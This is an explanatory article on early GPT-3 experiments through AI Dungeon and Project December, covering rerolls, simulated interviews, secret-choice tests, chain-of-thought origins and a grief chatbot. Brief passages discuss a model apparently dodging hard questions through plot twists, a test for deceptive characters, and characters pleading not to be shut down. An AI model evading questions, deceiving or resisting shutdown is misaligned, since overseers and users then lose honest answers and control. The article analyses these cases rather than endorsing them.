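A complete record would have fixed the arithmetic, but it would still have covered only questions that two critics, Marcus and Davis, had chosen for their difficulty. The result would also have depended on their scoring, which was strict in places. In one story, a diner has no spoon for their soup and asks a neighbour to share one. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant.

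Temperature 0 can distort the results too. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 and three differently worded correct answers have 0.2 each. A random draw is correct 60% of the time, but at temperature 0 the model returns the wrong answer every time. A contributor to *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* wrote that some of the failures people were sharing at the time had happened this way.

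The individual failures are still real. With randomness switched off, GPT-3's continuation did have the drinker of grape juice die. One such case refutes the claim that the model reliably understood everyday situations, just as one good transcript refutes the claim that it could never answer sensibly. The case also describes the model as it was in August 2020. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) reports that a question about Donald Trump's tweets, which had once drawn nonsense about corn and krill prices, by then got the same sensible answer every time.

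The test also accidentally compares the game with GPT-3 itself. The screening kept only questions the game had answered badly, yet GPT-3 continued 45% of them reasonably through the API. This might mean that Latitude's changes had made the model much worse, or that the screening had run on Griffin, since Marcus and Davis described the game only as using "some version of GPT-3". Chance could also produce the gap. If a model answers certain questions correctly half the time, screening them with a single try will remove about half, and the same model will answer about half of the remaining ones correctly on a second try.

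## Interviews with invented characters

One player set up an interview in AI Dungeon's custom mode by writing in the opening text that "you" were talking to the physicist Stephen Hawking, a very smart man who answers questions clearly and correctly. When the player typed a question, the most likely continuation was an answer from Hawking.

The reader who wrote to Marginal Revolution passed on one player's report that Dragon had written code and poetry, translated between languages and tutored the player in pharmacology. The reader had expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can solve problems of any kind) to take another 20 to 50 years, but after seeing such transcripts could imagine future textbooks dating its first appearance to 2020 or 2021. Some experimenters were more careful and recorded how they had obtained their answers.

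### Stephen Hawking and the bullet

In July 2020 the AI researcher Alex Turner asked a simulated Stephen Hawking what happens to a bullet shot straight up when the laws of physics change. He noted where he had rerolled an answer, and he rerolled none of the answers about the bullet.

Hawking said that the bullet would never come back without gravity and would fall to the ground with it. Turner then asked what would happen if gravity lasted three seconds after the shot and then stopped forever. Hawking correctly answered that the bullet would keep going up. He wrongly gave the same answer when Turner changed the three seconds to five minutes. Turner told him he was wrong and asked again, and this time Hawking said the bullet would fall.

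The right answer depends on the bullet's speed. Without air resistance, gravity takes away 9.8 metres per second every second, so a bullet that leaves the gun at speed v stops rising after this many seconds:

t = v / 9.8

If gravity stops while the bullet is still rising, the bullet escapes. A musket ball fired at 120 metres per second rises for 12 seconds, and a rifle bullet fired at 1,200 metres per second rises for 122. To escape after five minutes of gravity, a bullet would have to be fired at more than 2,940 metres per second, well above the speed of even a tank shell.

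Turner asked how long gravity would have to last for the bullet to fall back. Hawking said about two minutes, which Turner considered roughly correct because it fits a fast rifle. But any answer from 12 seconds to nearly three minutes fits some gun, so a guess had a good chance of seeming correct. Hawking then said that the bullet would escape after three minutes of gravity, which contradicted his two-minute answer. His earlier change of mind about the five minutes is also unimpressive, because there were only two possible outcomes and telling him he was wrong gave away the answer.

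Some replies copied the pattern of earlier ones. Hawking explained that a fire would go out underwater and in space because there is no oxygen. When Turner asked about a fire in a forest, the reply again mentioned a lack of oxygen, and Turner rerolled twice before getting one in which the forest burned. GPT-3 may have made the same kind of mistake in Marcus and Davis's test, when it wrote that the person who drank the grape juice died.

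Turner concluded that GPT-3's abilities depended heavily on context and that experimenters needed to get a "smart" instance. He had first warmed Hawking up with unrelated physics questions. Another player tried the same opening on Dragon, and in most attempts the bullet escaped even after five minutes of gravity. When Turner tried again, he found Hawking "quite a bit dumber". He probably got lucky in the original session, even though he had not rerolled the answers.

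On 19 August Turner added a note that GPT-2 had written the first reply in custom mode. This hardly affects the bullet interview, because its interesting answers came later. It matters more for an interview that began with a question about the clouds over New York turning to lead. The character first called the interviewer a liar, then, after some encouragement, described collapsing buildings and suffocating people. If Turner's opening text included the question, GPT-2 wrote the accusation and Dragon wrote the rest, so the accusation is not evidence about GPT-3's behavior.

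In another session, a character called GPT-3 said that the bullet hits something and explodes. The model then wrote the interviewer's next line, an objection that bullets do not work that way. Since the same model wrote both the mistake and the correction, the character's ignorance was a poor guide to what the model could produce, and a character's opinions may be too.

### Amalia Torres and the two buttons

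Harth (2020), in *The “AI Dungeons” Dragon Model is heavily path dependent*, described a test of Dragon on ethical questions. The opening introduced an interview with Amalia Torres, a utilitarian philanthropist known for friendly, brief and precise answers. The interviewer asked her whether to murder someone for no reason and whether to save a drowning child. Finally, the interviewer asked about two buttons, A, which kills ten random people, and B, which saves ten random children from malaria.

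Harth typed the interview turn by turn, rerolling Amalia's earlier answers until they were good, and then collected ten replies to the last question, about the buttons. Harth then pasted the same conversation into the game as a single opening text and collected ten more replies. These were much worse, and two recommended pressing both buttons, which would kill ten people. Harth repeated the experiment using the first answers Amalia gave, which were callous.

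| Amalia's earlier answers | How Harth entered the interview | Press B | Press A | Neither, both or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humane, after rerolls | Turn by turn | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| The same | Pasted | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Callous, first draws | Turn by turn | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| The same | Pasted | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The scoring makes the first gap look slightly larger than it is, because several of the pasted replies recommended the button that saves more lives without naming it. Still, the results puzzled Harth, who had assumed that the model predicts each word from the earlier words, regardless of who wrote them.

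A reader of the post solved the puzzle by linking to Walton's disclosure. In the pasted version, the reply about the buttons was the first reply of the game, so GPT-2 wrote it every time, and Harth had been comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3. The post had also advised that only the first reply in somebody else's transcript is easy to replicate, but in custom mode GPT-2 wrote that reply and GPT-3 wrote the rest.

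The two turn-by-turn interviews can be compared fairly because Dragon answered the last question in both and only Amalia's earlier answers differed. In the first interview, she called saving the child a moral responsibility, and none of her ten replies to the last question chose button A. In the second, she advised against saving the child and suggested that she might as well kill someone who was already in danger. Three of her ten replies then chose button A, although Harth could not tell whether she wanted to kill people or had mixed up the buttons.

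If the earlier answers made no difference, the chance that all three of those replies would fall in the second group is:

(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) = 0.11

This is weak evidence that the model continues whatever character the text has established. According to Walton, GPT-2 wrote Amalia's first answer in each interview, including the remark about dying by her hand, so one sample from the weaker model may have made Dragon's Amalia more callous.

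### The computer that switched off

Another player used the game to ask GPT-3 what its existence implied about takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI would advance after reaching roughly human ability. The player rerolled replies that were evasive or made no sense. Most questions needed no reroll, and a few needed several.

The player noticed that the game often avoided difficult requests through turns in the plot. When the player asked the AI character for a story about comets, for example, the game might write that the computer running the AI had switched off. The player joked that one could almost call this "misaligned values", since the model was only producing a probable continuation and the player wanted an answer.

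The model may have written this failure simply because it was a likely next event, since computers fail at critical moments in many stories about AI. One could also read it as evidence that something in the model wants to avoid hard questions and uses the plot to do so.

The link with difficulty seems to support a motive, but a model without one could show the same pattern. Suppose that good answers to an easy question have a total probability of 0.9, and interruptions such as a power cut have 0.1. With a harder question, the weight of the good answers drops from 0.9 to 0.1 while the weight of the interruptions stays the same. The probability of an interruption becomes:

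0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5

Interruptions are now five times as likely, only because the model has fewer good answers to offer. (In practice, bad answers would take up some of the difference.)

An experimenter could put the same hard question in an exam paper with an answer key, a kind of document in which computers rarely switch off. If there is a motive to avoid answering, other evasions should appear, such as a missing page. The experimenter could also continue the story by having the power come back on with the question still unanswered. A new excuse would then be needed if there is a motive to avoid answering, but not if the power cut was only a plot twist. Both tests need many rerolls and a comparison with stories in which nobody asks the AI anything difficult.

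Shanahan and colleagues suggest a related test for lies. If a model is making things up, its answers will vary widely when the user rerolls. A deceptive character may repeat one lie consistently, but has to change it for a listener who knows different facts. In their example, a dishonest car dealer lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. Someone who plays both buyers can expose the deception. Evasions that changed with what the player could check would be better evidence of a motive than a power cut. Even then, the motive might belong only to the character, unless unrelated characters evaded the same questions.

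The published takeoff interview cannot settle the matter, because the player had rerolled the evasions away.

In a later session, the player asked the AI why it was worse at square roots than a calculator. It replied that its network could only recognise images. When the player pointed out that the network predicted text, the character said the problem was that it had been trained on romance novels. Neither explanation is true of GPT-3, and the character changed its answer to fit the player's correction.

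### Twenty questions

Also in 2020, a GPT-3 user played twenty questions with the model, which was supposed to think of an animal. GPT-3 followed the conversation well, but the user saw no good way to argue that it had chosen an animal early in the game. Only the text carries over from one reply to the next, and the text did not name an animal. The network might have represented one internally while it processed the opening, but the user did not know how anyone could prove that. The user gave no transcript or count of rerolls.

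Shanahan and colleagues later used the same game, with the reroll test described earlier, as an analogy for how a model plays a character. They call the set of objects that still fit the answers a "superposition", a term from quantum physics, and each answer removes some objects from the set. Similarly, the text so far leaves many possible characters for the model to play, and each new line rules some of them out.

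The reroll test works best early in the game. If a cow, a horse and a pig are still equally likely, two reveals from the same point will name different animals two-thirds of the time. Once only a cow fits the answers, every reroll will name a cow, whether or not the model had chosen it in advance.

People can also play Twenty Questions without choosing an object. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares it with a "surprise version" described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the people answering have not agreed on a word and each only has to avoid contradicting the earlier answers. These people still have characters of their own, so the lack of a chosen object is weak evidence that a model has no character.

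### Later tests for a choice made in advance

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turned the reroll test into a controlled experiment. A program played four turns of Hangman against a model that was supposed to have a secret word. The researchers then copied the conversation into separate branches, asking for the word in one and asking in each of the others whether it was a particular candidate. The candidates were the revealed word and four others that fit the letters so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the revealed word and reject the rest.

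Four models each played 50 games and passed between 2% and 12% of them. One often confirmed several words, apparently playing along with whatever the questioner suggested. When the software saved a private note between turns, the largest model passed every game. Shanahan and colleagues had predicted that a hidden record of the object would easily solve the problem.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a different check, in which a privileged user interrupts a game of twenty questions to ask which word the model selected. But the model also generates this reply only when asked, so a single reply cannot show that the model chose the word earlier.

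Baldelli and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model cannot keep a secret if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose the letters so far fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses A. The correct reply depends on the secret word, but the model's probabilities depend only on the text, which is the same in both cases. The argument is convincing if the model is supposed to have picked a word at random. It does not rule out a model that always acts as if the word were "jazz", because then the text alone determines the word.

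Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found something close to this exception. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked about each number in 200 separate conversations. If a model has chosen one number, its probabilities of saying yes to the ten numbers should add up to 1. For 11 of the models the total was below 0.05, because they answered no for almost every number.

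One version of GPT-4o had a total of 0.985 at low randomness. It said yes to 7 about 90% of the time and to 6 in most of the remaining cases. This reflects a preference for 7 that the model shows across conversations, although it looks like a choice. With the numbers 1 to 3 and more randomness, the same model's total was 2.18, so it was saying yes to more than one number.

In another of their games, GPT-4o answered up to 250 comparison questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It finished 13.5% of the games without contradicting itself. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a fixed object. But when they gave GPT-4o both the object and the correct rankings, it still finished only 27.5% without a contradiction. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from trouble making the comparisons.

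Consistent answers don't prove that a choice was made either. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, simulated a game in which a player guesses a five-digit number from partial feedback. One simulated host picked a number at the start. The other never picked one, and based each reply on a random number that fit all its earlier replies. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average against both hosts. The smooth game of twenty questions in 2020 could likewise have gone the same way whether or not an animal had been chosen.

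Kocakir and Ugurdag also played five such games against ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026. In each game it said it had chosen a number and then contradicted itself, first between the fourth and seventh turns. Some newer systems keep a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, so the model can write the number down there. Whether a chat program sticks to a choice thus depends partly on the software around the model.

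### What the players kept

Rerolls affect an interview more than a single question, because every answer the player keeps becomes part of the next prompt. One experimenter reported rerunning GPT-3 about once every four or five inputs. If a share p of all draws is acceptable, the average number of reruns per input is (1 − p)/p. One rerun every four inputs gives p = 0.8, and one every five gives p = 0.83. The chance of getting through ten answers without a reroll is then between:

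0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 and 0.83¹⁰ = 0.16

Readers of the finished transcript see ten good answers in a row, but at least five out of six such interviews would have contained a bad answer if the experimenter had accepted the model's first answer to every question.

The player's preferences can also shape the character. Amalia was humane in the first interview partly because Harth had discarded her worse answers, and her later replies built on the ones Harth kept. Marcus and Davis did the opposite and dropped the questions that AI Dungeon had answered well.

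The experimenter who reported the rerun rate also made one of the better comparisons, between a human woman and an AI pretending to be one. Both characters answered the same questions, many of them from the Voight-Kampff test, the interrogation used in *Blade Runner* to tell humans from artificial people. The experimenter judged that the AI character did worse. This suggests that the description in the opening affected how human the answers sounded, even though GPT-3 wrote both sets. But the experimenter knew which character was which, and compared only one interview of each.

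Latitude's changes to the model add another uncertainty. In one interview, Turner described a deaf Chihuahua playing in the street as a car comes up behind it, honking. He expected the car to hit the dog, but the game had the driver jump out in a rage and beat the dog to death. Fine-tuning on adventure stories might explain the violence, or GPT-3 might have written something similar without it.

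## Characters that solved arithmetic step by step

In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon found that a character could solve arithmetic problems that the game usually got wrong when asked directly for the answer. Some posted their sessions on 4chan, and early users of OpenAI's API noticed the same thing. According to the writer Gwern Branwen, who keeps a history of the discovery in *NN Inner Monologue*, the game's Dragon model failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication, but could solve them when a player set up a fictional dialogue and coaxed a character through the steps.

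The characters, including Holo, a wolf girl from an anime series, stayed in role while they calculated. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a condensed version of a 2026 magazine article, describes players who asked a character to explain a maths problem step by step and got the solution in that character's voice. A 4chan user thought this made sense, because a program based on human language should answer best when people talk to it like a person. A Twitter user, KaryoKleptid, had the game test possible answers to a problem one by one until one fitted. The surviving accounts describe sessions that worked and don't record how many failed.

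### How written steps help

Suppose a player asks for 27 × 14 and wants only the answer. The network does a fixed amount of computing for each token. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) point out in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that if the first token has to give the answer, all the work must fit into a single pass. They compare this to giving a person a test without scratch paper.

Now suppose that a character explains the calculation:

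27 × 10 = 270

27 × 4 = 108

270 + 108 = 378

Each of the first two lines is easier to predict than the whole product. Once the model has written "270" and "108", it predicts the last line from text that includes both numbers, so it only has to add them instead of multiplying 27 by 14 in one pass.

The model uses the written numbers even if they are wrong. If it writes "98" instead of "108", the last line will probably read 368, which is the correct sum of the written numbers but the wrong product. EleutherAI tested GPT-3 on nested functions and often saw a mistake in one step carry through to the final answer, although splitting the problem into parts made GPT-3 much more reliable overall.

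Gwern offers a simple model of this. If each step is right with probability p, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. Five steps at 90% each give about 60%, while five steps at 99% give 95%. The product 27 × 14 takes three steps. Suppose that a model answers it correctly 20% of the time when asked directly:

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all three are right | Compared with a direct answer (20%) |
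|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | Worse |
| 70% | 34% | Better |
| 90% | 73% | Much better |
| 99% | 97% | Much better |

Writing out the steps hurts a model that often gets individual steps wrong. Gwern estimates that the technique works only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters. That would explain why players found it on Dragon but not in the GPT-2 game, whose model had 1.5 billion.

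Dragon could have written out the steps without prompting, but usually didn't. Gwern speculates that people rarely show their working in the text GPT-3 learned from, so the most likely continuation of a question on its own is an answer without steps.

### Separating the steps from the character

The players' prompts added a character, a conversation and written steps at the same time, and the players often supplied hints along the way. The character may have helped only by making the steps likely, since a teacher who has just agreed to explain something will probably go on to explain it. Or describing a character as clever may make correct numbers more likely, even without written steps.

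An experimenter could separate the effect of the character from the effect of the steps by giving the model the same 50 multiplications with both, with each alone, and with neither. None of the early accounts describes such a test. One player tried several characters on another task, balancing parentheses. Characters presented as mathematicians did badly, and a fictional calculator seemed more reliable until it also made mistakes. But the player reworded the prompt each time, moved to the paid version partway through and kept no score, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the characters.

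Reynolds and McDonell removed the character and the human guide, and just added the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" after a question. In one example, f(x) is x times x, and the question asks for f(f(3)), which is 81. GPT-3 correctly replaced the inner f(3) with 3 × 3, but then multiplied by 3 only once more and got 27. On the next line it correctly worked out that f(3) is 9, but gave 27 again. Reynolds and McDonell warn elsewhere in the paper that once a model has given an answer, any further working only rationalises it, which may be why GPT-3 repeated 27.

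They also came close to testing a character without steps, in translation from French to English. One prompt contained only the names of the two languages, while another introduced a "masterful French translator". On a smaller version of GPT-3, the translator prompt scored 26.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 23.5 for the plain prompt. On a larger version, it scored 32.9, compared with 33.3. The prompts differed in other ways too, and translation is not arithmetic, but the result is a reason to doubt that an expert character reliably improves the output.

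Later work showed that working step by step can help without any character. In 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* reported results for a prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking but gave no worked examples. The prompt raised the accuracy of one of OpenAI's models from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K set. OpenAI had trained this model to follow instructions, so the same prompt might have helped the base model behind Dragon less. The figures also don't show whether adding a character would have improved accuracy further.

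If Holo and a schoolteacher both calculate the answer 378, the skill comes from the model parameters they share, and the prompt produces their different manners. Having this skill in common is not evidence that the two characters have the same aim.

### Robertson's recursive sum

Zachary Robertson went further and tried to get the game to propose a procedure and carry it out. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), he describes asking AI Dungeon how to sum a list recursively, by handling one item and then applying the same rule to the rest. He said in advance that he would mention any rerolls.

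The game's first explanation was confused. It started from an empty list and agreed with Robertson that one should take an item from the list, but when he asked how, it replied that this was impossible and the program would crash. Robertson called the second explanation good, but it set a total to zero and then added the total to itself for every item, so the total would have stayed at zero.

The game's next suggestion was to split the list in half, which can work. When Robertson objected, the suggestion changed to thirds. He steered the game back to taking one item at a time, an idea hinted at in its first answer. The final procedure therefore depended heavily on his questions.

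To carry it out, he used two separate sessions. One removed the first number from the list, and the other added that number to a running total. A full run on the list 9, 3, 4, 5 went like this:

| List so far | Number removed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| 4, 5 | 4 | 12 + 4 = 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 + 5 = 21 |

The total is correct. Robertson rerolled twice during the run, both times because the reply did not answer the question, rather than to get the right sum. GPT-3 did the small steps, but Robertson handled the recursion by carrying the numbers between sessions and deciding what to ask next.

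The game made mistakes in other sessions. It once gave 0 plus 4 as 5, and corrected itself after Robertson pointed out the error. For 455 plus 38 it gave 483 and added, "I remembered to carry this time!" The correct answer is 493, so it had not carried. A pupil who had just been corrected might well write that sentence, but it does not show what the network computed.

After Robertson explained carrying, the game got the next two sums right, both of which required it. Then he asked for 115 plus 23, which needs no carrying. The game carried a 1 anyway and arrived at 1,241. The correction had changed how the character added, but the character still couldn't reliably tell when to carry.

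Robertson was "reasonably confident" that anyone patient could reproduce his results in an hour. One reader switched on Dragon, pasted the same opening question into custom mode and got a much weaker answer, which recommended a function called recursive_sum(). Robertson replied that the reader had probably given up too early and should mark the questions and answers with "Q:" and "A:". He added that an exact match was unlikely unless the reader copied his sessions.

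Another possible explanation is that the reader was judging GPT-2. Walton disclosed that August that GPT-2 wrote the first reply in custom mode. If that was already true when Robertson played, GPT-2 wrote his first answer too. This can't explain all the trouble, because the reader also complained that later replies in other sessions became more and more confused, and a second reader with a paid account had difficulties as well.

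Another commenter worried that the most impressive demonstrations would be the ones where it was hardest to see how much work the human had done, but thought this applied only a little to Robertson's demonstration. Robertson agreed that finding the right prompts had not been easy and said he had almost quit several times.

### From forum posts to controlled tests

Reynolds and McDonell credited Robertson and KaryoKleptid in February 2021. They noted that a person had guided GPT-3 through each demonstration, which made the method hard to use for large tests. In September, Recchia fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-Neo, on written-out long division (*Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, 2021). Recchia taught it to find remainders with relatively few examples, while earlier researchers had reached less than 40% accuracy on that task with two million training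 examples.

The best-known work came from Google in January 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues named the technique and measured its effect in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight sample questions and tested two versions of the prompt, one with only the answers and one with the working before each answer. The model then received a new question, with no character and nobody to guide it. In their example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt gave only answers, but when the prompt included the working, it subtracted 20, added 6 and got 9.

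The worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, beat a version of GPT-3 that had been fine-tuned for such problems and had a second model to check its answers. PaLM also scored 75.6%, up from the previous best of 69.4%, on StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of general knowledge. It scored 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, compared with 84% for a sports enthusiast.

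The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly, as in the first row of the table for 27 × 14. Performance on problems that needed only one step improved little or got worse.

Wei and colleagues also tried to find out why the steps helped, using Google's LaMDA model. They considered these explanations:

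- **More computing time.** They had the model write a row of dots before its answer, as long as the equation it needed. This worked about as well as a direct answer, so extra tokens alone were not enough.
- **Better recall of relevant knowledge.** They put the working after the answer. This did not help either. In the case of 27 × 14, "270" and "108" would arrive too late to affect "378".
- **The equation.** They had the model write only an equation first. This helped with problems of one or two steps, but not much with GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is a large part of the difficulty.

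The researchers' test of writing style is the closest they came to testing whether a character matters. Three of them independently wrote out the steps for the same examples, and one also wrote a terse version. The scores varied, but every version did much better than examples that gave only the answers. This makes it less likely that the players' successes depended on Holo's way of talking, although none of the researchers wrote in her voice.

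### The dispute over priority

In April 2026 The Atlantic published an article by Alex Reisner, listed on his website as "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'". In his summary there, Reisner accuses the AI industry of "just copying a trick that was invented by gamers on 4chan". Gwern's *April 2026 News* lists the article under another title and credits the discovery to both 4chan and LessWrong, the forum where Robertson had posted.

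The players were about 18 months ahead of Google in getting a model to solve arithmetic step by step. Researchers could have known about their work, since Reynolds and McDonell had described it. Wei and colleagues cite that paper only for the observation that results vary with the examples in a prompt, though they could also have credited the players' earlier demonstrations.

The general idea of having a model write out its reasoning is older than the players' discovery. Wei and colleagues trace it to a 2017 project by Ling and others, who trained a model to solve word problems by explaining the steps in ordinary language. Robertson called his own idea "un-original". The players showed something narrower, that a large language model would work through a problem in steps without being trained to, if the text it was continuing prompted it to. This was new and important, and Gwern lists it among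 GPT-3's abilities that nobody had predicted.

Neither the dates nor the citation is evidence for the charge that the Google team copied the idea from the players. Gwern describes the academic versions as rediscoveries, and there were several. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that Nye and colleagues had used "scratchpads" of intermediate results before the Google paper, both in fine-tuning and in prompts.

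A player's session could not show how often the method worked, or whether a correct answer came from the steps, a hint or a lucky reroll. Wei and colleagues could answer these questions because they ran the same problems with and without the steps. They also took the model's most probable continuation each time, so they could not choose among rerolls.

According to Lara Translate's summary, Reisner also argues that the models only imitate worked solutions in their training data, and that the written steps sometimes have no real connection to the answer. In Google's tests, though, the steps helped only when they came before the answer, so there they did contribute to it. They can still be an unreliable account of the calculation. Of 50 correct answers that Wei and colleagues checked by hand, two had faulty working.

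Developers now train models on worked solutions, then have them attempt many problems with checkable answers and adjust the models' parameters to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Most of these models reason step by step in writing, although Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called recurrent depth to do some of its reasoning outside the written steps.

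## Project December and chatbots built from a written personality

Project December offers long text conversations with one invented character at a time, and it originally ran on the same OpenAI models as AI Dungeon. The game designer Jason Rohrer released it in September 2020. He wrote on his forum that users would be logging into a fictional research lab from 1982 (jasonrohrer, 2020, *Project December is out now*).

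The website imitates an old computer terminal and addresses the user as Professor Pedersen. At launch, $5 bought 1,000 "compute credits" to spend on talking to characters, which the site calls "personality matrices". The ready-made characters included Samantha, a warm companion, and C41N, a machine that wants to destroy humanity. Users could also write their own.

### From a paragraph to a character

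In a mid-2021 interview published by CodeNewbie, Rohrer explained that a user created a matrix by writing an introductory paragraph about the character and one sample of its speech. Mitchell mentions sample responses, but Rohrer said the software accepted only one. Rohrer sometimes called writing this text "training" a personality, but it was prompting, because it didn't change the model's parameters.

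Suppose a user describes Ines, a retired lighthouse keeper who hates small talk, and gives the sample line "Storm's coming. Shut the door." The user then asks her about the sea.

1. The software adds the question to the conversation so far, which began with the description and the sample line.
2. The model continues this text as a dialogue.
3. The model often writes the user's next line as well, so the software has to remove it.
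4. The software blocks any reply that exactly repeats Ines's last reply or the user's question.
5. The user sees the reply, which becomes part of the next prompt.

The sample line also sets the length of the replies. Rohrer found that beginners wrote far too much, so their characters answered everything with a long paragraph and seemed not to listen. A wordy Shakespeare character, for example, might answer every question with an unrelated sonnet.

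Short replies also kept the model on the subject. Rohrer said that without user input, it might start a sensible recipe for banana cream pie and end by adding a ground-up mouse. In a conversation, the user steers it back every few sentences. *Chatting with the dead* (Henrickson, 2023) quotes his explanation that the user's responses "provide the skeleton".

### Why the characters died

OpenAI charged for the words in the prompt as well as those in the reply, and each prompt had to include the conversation so far. Suppose that the description and sample line take 100 words and each exchange takes 40. Sixteen exchanges with GPT-3 then cost Rohrer:

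16 × 100 + 40 × (1 + 2 + … + 16) = 7,040 words

The finished text is only 740 words long. Rohrer recalled a price of about 6 cents per thousand words, which makes the bill 42 cents. A user who spent 100 credits on the conversation would have paid him 50 cents.

Users chose a character's budget of credits at the start and could not add to it later. A hundred credits bought about 100 short replies from GPT-2 but only about 16 from GPT-3. As the credits ran out, the software garbled the character's lines more and more until the character "died". Rohrer had added the garbling as a visual effect, so it is not evidence that the model was failing.

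Rohrer attributes the limit to the price of running the models, which fits how OpenAI billed him, while IFLScience attributes it to storage costs. Rohrer also didn't want to surprise users with a large charge or show a counter during the conversation, and he liked the emotional effect of having to say goodbye.

IFLScience reported one user's account of a character that begged not to die. In the thread jasonrohrer started, another user described talking to HAL 9000 after a notice that it was corrupt. The user asked HAL not to leave, and it said it wouldn't. When the user asked how to fix it, HAL suggested that the user make love to it. In both cases, HAL was responding to a subject the user had raised.

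Rohrer later added a "kill" command, which ended a conversation early and returned the unused credits. A user suggested giving the character last words. Rohrer planned to insert a stage direction saying that the human kills the computer, and then prompt the computer for a final line. Mitchell compares the result to HAL's death scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

After such a stage direction, a plea or a farewell is a likely continuation, whatever the model is like. An experimenter could replace the stage direction with one in which the human goes to lunch, sample many final lines from each version, and see whether the pleas still appear.

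### Living with an odd reply

In AI Dungeon, a player can edit or reroll an odd reply, which Mitchell says makes the player more of a co-author than a reader. But Project December's users have to continue from whatever the character says. Mitchell describes this as defamiliarization, the critic Viktor Shklovsky's term for making things strange so that people see them afresh. Mitchell argues that the cryptic instructions, the fictional laboratory and the unavoidable deaths encourage users to think critically about the technology.

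Mitchell bases this on the design of the two works and a discussion among users, and did not measure how people reacted. The same features could make users less critical. Mitchell himself notes that the last words begin to create an emotional connection with the character.

He also thinks Rohrer's description of Samantha as "the first machine with a soul" echoes the site's parody of technology advertising. Rohrer seems to have been more serious. He told CodeNewbie that users were talking to "what seems to be a conscious entity" and that everyone should have the experience, although he conceded that it was probably a trick.

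A good conversation in Project December is better evidence of consistency than an equally good one in AI Dungeon, because Project December has no retry button. If one reply in ten is out of character, only about 19% of 16-reply conversations will be free of lapses, whereas an AI Dungeon player can reroll every out-of-character reply.

Users of Project December could still be selective in other ways. They could kill a disappointing character, recover the credits and start again, and one user created about 125 personalities. They could also cut lines from a transcript before sharing it. Rohrer once told Samantha that a Christian friend had said she had no soul. She answered that this was very nice, and agreed when he suggested that souls were a burden to humans. She then said that without a soul she could have sex with her friends. Rohrer removed that line before sending the conversation to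 his friend.

The short lives of the GPT-3 characters also hid the model's loss of earlier text in long conversations. The example's 740 words fit easily into GPT-3's context window, so the description never dropped out. Rohrer said that in longer conversations a character would forget the user's name after about ten minutes.

Some characters quickly became inconsistent. The day after the release, a user reported that a character had gone "in one sec" from a master of fear and anger to one of mercy and kindness. That character probably ran on GPT-2, because Rohrer's announcement described a model released about nine months earlier.

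### The simulation of Jessica

Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian user, had already made several characters when he decided in the autumn of 2020 to simulate his fiancée, Jessica, who had died eight years earlier at 23. He posted part of the conversation on Reddit, where Rohrer saw it. Rohrer told the journalist Jason Fagone about it, and Fagone's article appeared in the San Francisco Chronicle in July 2021.

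Henrickson writes that Barbeau trained the system on Jessica's old text and Facebook messages. Rohrer says Barbeau wrote a short paragraph about her and supplied one sample of her texting, which Rohrer thought was only a line or two long. Rohrer is the better source on this point because he wrote the software. If he is right, the model had very little information about Jessica.

In a passage that Henrickson reproduces from the Chronicle, Barbeau asks the Jessica chatbot whether she can see his tears. She says she can, and asks whether they are really tears or his soul crying. When he says his heart is breaking, she says she is sorry. Elsewhere in the conversation, he asks where she is, and she says she is everywhere and nowhere at once.

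These replies are moving, but none of them requires knowledge of Jessica's life. A description of a dead woman and a grieving man's questions would make such lines likely. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) contrasts services that preserve a person's own stories with those that generate fluent speech with no visible source. The lines about tears are closer to the second kind, since a reader can't trace them to anything Jessica wrote.

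The Chronicle wrote that the simulation seemed to have a mind of its own and to be perceptive about emotions. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) reports that the simulation gave Barbeau comfort and a sense of farewell. He knew that he was talking to a program and that his messages influenced its replies.

Henrickson argues that readers fill in the gaps in such text. Jessica had been fascinated by hidden meanings in words, so someone who had known her could take a vague reply as typical of her. Rohrer thought that about half the meaning came from the reader, and compared the effect to seeing faces in clouds.

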